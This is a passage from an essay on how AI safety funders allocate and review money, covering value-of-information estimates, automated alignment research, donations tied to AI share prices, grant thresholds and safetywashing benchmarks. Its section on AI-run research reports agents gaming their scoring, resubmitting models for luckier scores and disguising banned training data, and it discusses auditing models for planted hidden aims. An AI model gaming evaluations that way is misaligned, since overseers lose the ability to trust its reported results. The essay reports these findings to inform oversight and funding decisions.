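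The funder can avoid most of this loss by funding its best guess, interpretability, while it waits for the study. If it spends evenly over the two years, a quarter of the money goes to interpretability before the result, and the rest goes to whichever area looks best afterward. The total is 0.25 × 5.7 + 0.75 × 7.45 = 7.01 basis points. This works only if the funder hasn't already promised the rest of the money, so grants that it can end after six months are worth some extra paperwork.

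### Studies that could change the choice

One of the most useful studies would measure how many hidden aims interpretability tools find that behavioural tests miss. If they find none, the earlier $10 million interpretability grant is worth nothing. If the two methods fail independently, it is worth 0.2 basis points. Deployment safety is worth 0.15 basis points in either case.

If the two outcomes are equally likely, a funder who knew the answer would get an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175 basis points from each $10 million, compared with 0.15 from choosing deployment safety now. For a $50 million decision with constant returns, the improvement is 0.125 basis points, which is worth around $8 million at deployment safety's price of about $67 million per basis point. A good $2 million study would be a bargain, even if it removed only half of the uncertainty.

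Other studies could change the choice in different ways:

| Study | Result that would move money |
|---|---|
| Hide a training run in a working data centre and ask inspectors to find it | Repeated failures would weaken the case for verification grants |
| Return to developers a year after outside tests | Few repairs would lower the value of further testing |
| Reconstruct the internal computations behind a real incident | A hidden aim would shift weight towards interpretability |
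| Track whether developers use safety findings to improve capabilities | Frequent use would favour research with fewer commercial applications |

Gan's results support the last of these. In the version of the model where customers can use all the computing power that research frees, knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities would remove the regulator's largest regret, the 5.9 percentage points mentioned earlier. Knowing whether safety research was unproductive would remove none of that regret, because the best allocation would hardly change. Gan assumes the knowledge is free and perfect, so the model doesn't estimate the value of a real study.

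A study has value to a funder only if some possible result would change how the funder spends its money. This applies even to studies of how well safety research works, which sounds like the most important thing to find out.

### Research done by AI

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of safety research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any result. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one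 another's methods.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly preserved the models' general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

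The comparison favored the agents. They could test a method and improve it, but the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher cost $150. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 before paying for chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

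In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covers only those failures, so the scores don't show that the automated work could nearly replace full training.

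Every part of the experiment depended on having a score to improve, and there is no such score for a hidden aim that nobody knows how to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AIs doing this research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned model.

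Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in others it disguised banned training data. None of the methods the paper reports came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Wait, buy computing power or fund diplomacy?

The prospect of cheap automated research seems to be a reason to delay spending. If research becomes four times cheaper in two years, and there is a 60% chance that it will still be in time to be useful, a dollar saved today buys an expected 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times as much useful research as a dollar spent now.

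Undetected errors can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose one automated result in five is wrong, nobody notices, and each wrong result does three times as much harm as a good one does good. The average result is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 of a good one. A saved dollar that would be worth 2.4 dollars without these errors is worth only 2.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 of a dollar spent on reliable research now. Waiting makes sense for problems with trustworthy tests, such as resistance to known jailbreaks, but not for problems where people can't yet tell a good answer from a bad one.

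Building those tests is a better use of money now, because automated researchers can't improve a score that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues suggest methods for turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, and for estimating how often very rare failures occur. Experienced people who can check automated results will also become more valuable if there are far more results to check.

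Buying computing power is harder to justify as a general policy. Testing the experiment's roughly 150 methods for each failure took only about 75 chip-hours of training, because the models were small and each run was short. Studying failures that appear only after days of work would take far more. According to Gan, one leading developer buys most of its computing power years ahead and says that demand has exceeded its capacity in the past. A funder planning large experiments might therefore reserve capacity in advance. But it shouldn't stockpile chips for an unspecified future project, since newer chips may soon outperform them, and computing power alone doesn't give outsiders access to a frontier model.

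Some work gains very little from faster research. If AI speeds up a share a of a project by a factor of k, the whole project becomes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ k)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a five-year interpretability project ten times as fast. The project would then take 1.4 years. If AI can speed up only the drafting and analysis in a five-year diplomatic project, and these make up a tenth of the work, the same tenfold improvement would reduce the project to about four and a half years, because ministers would still have to trust one another and win over their legislatures.

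This is a good argument for starting diplomacy early, provided it has a realistic chance of succeeding. The argument also applies to building secure test facilities and persuading developers to give evaluators access. It would be weaker if AI advice helped governments agree much faster, but there is little reason to plan on that yet.

Waiting could also leave safety research further behind capability research, according to Chen and colleagues. Automation could speed up both, but capability research may gain more because it often gets quick, clear feedback, while the hardest safety failures may take days of observation to appear.

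### Money that follows share prices

A funder also has to guess how much others will spend next year, which increasingly depends on how much AI companies are worth. In September 2026, before Anthropic listed on the stock market, Stan reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

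Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share. The price opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, shows what that did to the stock set aside for charity by the company and its employees:

| Share price | Value of the charitable commitments |
|---|---|
| About $95, early on the first day | $156 billion |
| $87.64, on 23 November | $144 billion |
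| $83, the listing price | $136 billion |

The $12 billion lost in three trading sessions is at least 16 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. But much of the money in these totals may go to global health, animal welfare or local charities rather than AI safety, and most of its owners haven't announced how they will divide it.

The table leaves out a separate promise by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes adds that Anthropic may put another 2% of the company into its charitable fund each time its value rises by 50%, so in a boom the fund's shares gain value and it may also receive more of them.

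Little of the money is available immediately. Most existing shareholders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days (until mid-May 2027), and the founders for up to a year. Exceptions include up to 10% of ordinary employees' holdings, which they can sell from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are reserved for charity and have no annual payout requirement. If the short forecast is right, half the remaining time could pass before the founders can sell freely.

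The price could be very different by then. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest listings, more than half of which fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their listing price, the $144 billion would become about $68 billion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so weaker demand for AI could hurt it badly. Investors expect OpenAI to be the next large listing, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes a market that had already cooled.

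Donors connected with AI safety have relied on a volatile fortune before. In October 2022, effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding, had an estimated $32.3 billion available to it. More than half belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that people in the movement have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

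A safety funder can sometimes do more good by holding AI shares than by holding cash. Suppose $100 million of shares will become either $150 million or $50 million with equal probability. If a dollar does three times as much good in the boom, because faster progress brings more danger, the shares are worth (150 × 3 + 50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 250 units of good, compared with 200 for cash. If a dollar does three times as much good after the crash, perhaps because a scandal caused it and investigators need money, the shares are worth only 150, while cash is still worth 200. A funder that supports independent evaluators should therefore keep the money for those grants in cash, even if it leaves the rest in shares.

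The expected wave of donations gives funders a reason to spend on different things before and after it arrives. If other donors triple their spending on a field, the logarithmic formula used earlier implies that the next dollar will buy a third as much. So funding ordinary projects that new donors would support is worth more now than it will be after the donations arrive. According to KSL, Berger has said that Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster in response to these trends.

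When the new funding arrives, people who can judge proposals may be scarcer than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job for AI safety, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. That would be at least $17–33 million each. Their work includes finding founders and designing new projects as well as reading applications, so a grantmaker hired in May, when employees' shares become easier to sell, may still be learning the job when the money arrives. Hiring one now would cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

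## Reviewing an allocation and changing it

A grant that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 basis points has no effect that a reviewer can observe. Even a hundred such grants would raise the chance of a decade without a catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the grants had worked. A reviewer has to check instead whether the funded work succeeded and whether anyone used it.

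### Signs of progress

| Kind of work | Signs of progress | Misleading proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Auditors who don't know the secret find planted aims that behavioural tests miss; a developer retrains or delays a model because of internal evidence | Number of papers |
| International agreements | Inspectors find a hidden training run in a working data centre; officials from both sides mark up a draft; governments require companies to report serious incidents | Summit statements |
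| Deployment safety | A test changes a release, a safeguard or a user's access; the repair still holds when testers return; staff discover incidents sooner | Number of tests run |

Proxies such as the number of papers published or tests run are popular because they are easy to count, but they don't measure whether the work is useful. A team can publish ten papers on a method that performs worse than a linear probe, and a developer can run thousands of tests that don't change any decisions.

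Incident counts are just as misleading. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of self-driving cars, whose makers report crashes and disengagements of the automated system. A company can count these events accurately and still not know whether its cars are safer than a rival's. Suppose AI developers had 200 serious incidents last year and reported half of them, then had 300 this year and reported a quarter. The published count would fall from 100 to 75 even though the actual number rose by half.

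Decisions that testing changed are harder to count than tests, because a developer may say it would have made a repair anyway. Testers can reduce this problem by asking the developer to write down, before testing starts, which results would delay the release.

Funders can test their own judgment in a similar way. Grantmakers at what is now Coefficient Giving practise making and tracking predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). If a grantmaker gives ten independent grants an 80% chance each of meeting their targets and only five do, the grantmaker was probably overconfident. If the 80% estimates were accurate, five or fewer grants would meet their targets only about 3% of the time.

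### Rules written before the results

People who have backed a project for two years can usually find a reason to back it for a third. A rule with a date and a threshold makes that harder. Suppose the $100 million budget starts in January 2027. The funder commits $60 million at once and holds back $16 million for interpretability, $12 million for agreements and $12 million for deployment safety. Its rules might look like this:

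| Kind of work | Date | Threshold | If the work misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safety | 30 September 2027 | Outside tests have led to at least four documented changes, at two or more developers | $6 million moves to agreements |
| Interpretability | 31 December 2027 | Auditors using the tools find at least 2 of 20 planted aims that the best behavioural methods missed | $8 million moves to deployment safety |
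| International agreements | 31 March 2028 | Inspectors find at least 7 of 10 hidden training runs and wrongly accuse an honest operator in at most 1 of 10 trials | $6 million moves to deployment safety |

If developers ignore what testers find, more testing won't help much, but an agreement might oblige them to act. If inspectors can't detect cheating on a treaty, the money for agreements may do more good in safeguards that don't need one. The funder shouldn't move money to a kind of work that has just missed its own threshold, but can hold it in reserve until there is a better use for it.

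The threshold is only 2 out of 20 because a higher one would reject useful tools too often. Tools that find a fifth of the aims that behavioural methods miss would fail a threshold of 2 about 7% of the time, but a threshold of 4 about 41% of the time. If the tools are useless and auditors guess right 2% of the time, they would pass the threshold of 2 about 6% of the time. The audit would need to start with about 48 models, because the best questioning tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of runs, and at that rate it would leave about 20 aims unfound.

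Grantees who know an audit's threshold may work towards passing the audit instead of solving the problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An independent group should therefore plant new aims for each audit. The funder should also base thresholds on its adjusted estimates, because the optimizer's curse makes the original ones too high.

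Strict thresholds suit established work better than new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a side project that became the MATS training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If continued funding had depended on results from the first cohort, the programme could easily have ended. But MATS is a success chosen with hindsight, and many other side projects presumably deserved to end.

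Reallocation rules also make hiring harder for grantees, who can't offer permanent jobs with money that may disappear in three months. Six months' notice would help. The funder should be free to overrule a threshold, provided it writes down the reason first.

### Safety scores that follow capability

An allocation can appear to be working because models are becoming more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, and measured how easily it could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single capability score, weighted to vary as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark,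 where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
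| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks were hardly distinguishable from capability tests. The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject being measured. Of two ways to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

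A safety gain that comes from greater capability can be real, since a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions, but it would have happened without the grant. If a benchmark rises by 10 points with each new generation of models and a grantee's model gains 12, the grantee should get credit for about 2. On a benchmark like the one for sycophancy, where more capable models did worse, holding the score steady could be an achievement. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

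Their models are now old, but later work has refined the argument. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applied a similar audit to academic papers' claims about capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety emerges from how systems, users and circumstances interact, which a score for the model alone can't capture.

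*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. In one, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide whether the behaviour was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Correlation with capability again depended on the metric. Scores that rewarded models for spotting unsafe behaviour rose with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly cleared hardly rose.

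The same study shows why a reviewer shouldn't act on a few results. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Dependent evaluators and shared advice

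Independent evaluators need developers' cooperation, and some also receive developers' money indirectly. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers helped to set up, paid SecureBio to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois to evaluate hacking risks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reviewers chose the projects from more than 100 proposals. Competition reduces the risk of favouritism, but the funder should still check what evaluators report and when. An evaluator that never reports anything worse than the developer's own findings, or publishes bad news only after the release, may be too dependent on the developer. The contract should specify who can delay publication and for how long.

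Funders also have conflicts of interest. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list based partly on best guesses, forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That would be 14% of the listed funders' total, and the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Personal ties are also common because the field is small. Berger disclosed in his 2026 letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS. Anyone with a conflict should disclose it and should also stay out of the decision, as the S-process requires.

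Having many funders doesn't guarantee a variety of opinions. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the listed money in 2025 and would supply 56% in 2026. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. Lightcone Commons has a separate process, but its first backers include Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is also Coefficient Giving's main funding source.

If these funders share a mistake, they will all reject the same kinds of proposal for similar reasons. A funder can check for this by sending a sample of rejected applications to people outside its network, without telling them that the applications were rejected. If the outsiders favor the same few proposals, those deserve another look, although the disagreement wouldn't prove that the outsiders were right.

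### More money than people can use

Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its spending on technical safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. One grant gives the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four, so its average yearly support will be more than 2.6 times as large.

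Not every organisation can grow that quickly. Suppose a group of 20 triples in size within a year. If each of the 40 newcomers takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, the original staff lose 40% of their working hours. Signs of trouble include unspent grants, senior jobs that stay vacant, and new projects that start late. A funder could postpone the next instalment for any group that has spent less than 70% of its planned budget, unless the group has found a cheaper way to do the work.

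Grantmakers are under the same strain. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 Coefficient Giving post, estimated that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 to $56,000 an hour. Long queues, unread progress reports and automatic renewals would show that the workload had become too heavy.

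A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and was puzzled that funders didn't just pay them. The reply suggested that a grantee may want money from other sources, its extra work may be worthwhile but below the funder's bar, it may have had a recent grant, or it may be waiting for a review. The last two reasons show that the shortage of staff holds up funding. The first is an opportunity for smaller donors, who can give the grantee money from a source other than Coefficient Giving.

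But more staff may not be enough. In an earlier exchange, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the foundation, agreed that lack of staff had held back funding, but said it had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Creating a new organisation takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant to an existing one. A funder short of staff will therefore be tempted to renew grants, even when the most useful project doesn't exist yet.

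### What funders publish, and what critics want

Funders sometimes publish their mistakes. Berger said the foundation had spent slowly on technical safety partly because it had failed to hire senior staff, and partly because it was disappointed with earlier grants. He also thought it had been slow to hire for information security, and wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to the political backlash. In his review, he mentions the staff's predictions about grants but gives no results from them.

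Critics in the field want more from funders than occasional admissions of error. One, whose advocacy group closed after the main funders turned it down, complained in 2025 that their rejections contained no scores and little explanation. He wanted funders to score applications against written criteria and to hire more people with experience at conventional foundations. He found nobody on the five largest funders' AI safety teams who had made grants at a conventional foundation. Another critic wanted a public account of what went wrong with Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI.

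Grantmakers replied that estimates of cost-effectiveness are too unreliable to replace judgment, and that applicants would chase any published target, for example by scheduling pointless meetings. The first critic had an obvious interest in the matter, but he was right that a funder can't check whether it follows its principles unless it writes down how they apply. The Long-Term Future Fund averages its reviewers' scores, on a scale from −5 to +5, but readers can't learn much from a single number without criteria.

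Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations it had to help create, so it had no applications to score. It also wants to avoid behaving like a "strategic funder" who treats grantees almost as subcontractors. A reasonable compromise is to score ordinary applications against written criteria, and to record predictions and a stopping point for organisations the funder helps create.

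This record matters more when grants are approved quickly, since a grant that fewer people examine beforehand should be examined more carefully afterwards. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first discussing it.

### Public money

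Public bodies generally have to give all applicants the same information, deadlines and criteria, so a ministry that gave $10 million to one mathematician after 12 days would have to explain why nobody else could apply. They also generally have to keep reviewers from judging applications in which they have an interest. This is hard in AI safety, because the people best able to judge a proposal often work for a developer or a rival applicant. Reviewers from neighbouring fields such as network security or arms control can fill some of the places on a panel.

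American programmes for homeless people show how detailed the criteria can be. In one set of local competitions held under federal law, applicants were scored against a written list. A rehousing project could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges assessed the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the scores. A government could similarly award points to a testing team whose earlier findings had led to repairs, but it would need other criteria for teams with no record.

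Budget cycles limit when a government can move money. If departments submit their plans in October for a year that starts in April, a review on 31 December comes too late, and the money may stay where it is for another year. Reviews should finish before the plans are due. Funders should also state any conditions for ending or moving a grant in the original call for proposals, since changing them later would be unfair to those who applied under the old ones. If a legislature has voted separate sums for diplomacy and research, it may have to approve any transfer between them. A small unassigned reserve, voted at the start, would avoid some of the delay.

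Officials must also be able to explain the choice to auditors, legislators and unsuccessful applicants. Expert approval alone won't satisfy an auditor, but a falsely precise figure, such as 0.15 basis points of added safety, would be worse. The department can publish its estimate and plausible range for each factor, the reviewers' main disagreements, and the result that would change its decision. If a test reveals how to defeat a safeguard, the department can publish a summary and give the details to a security-cleared committee.
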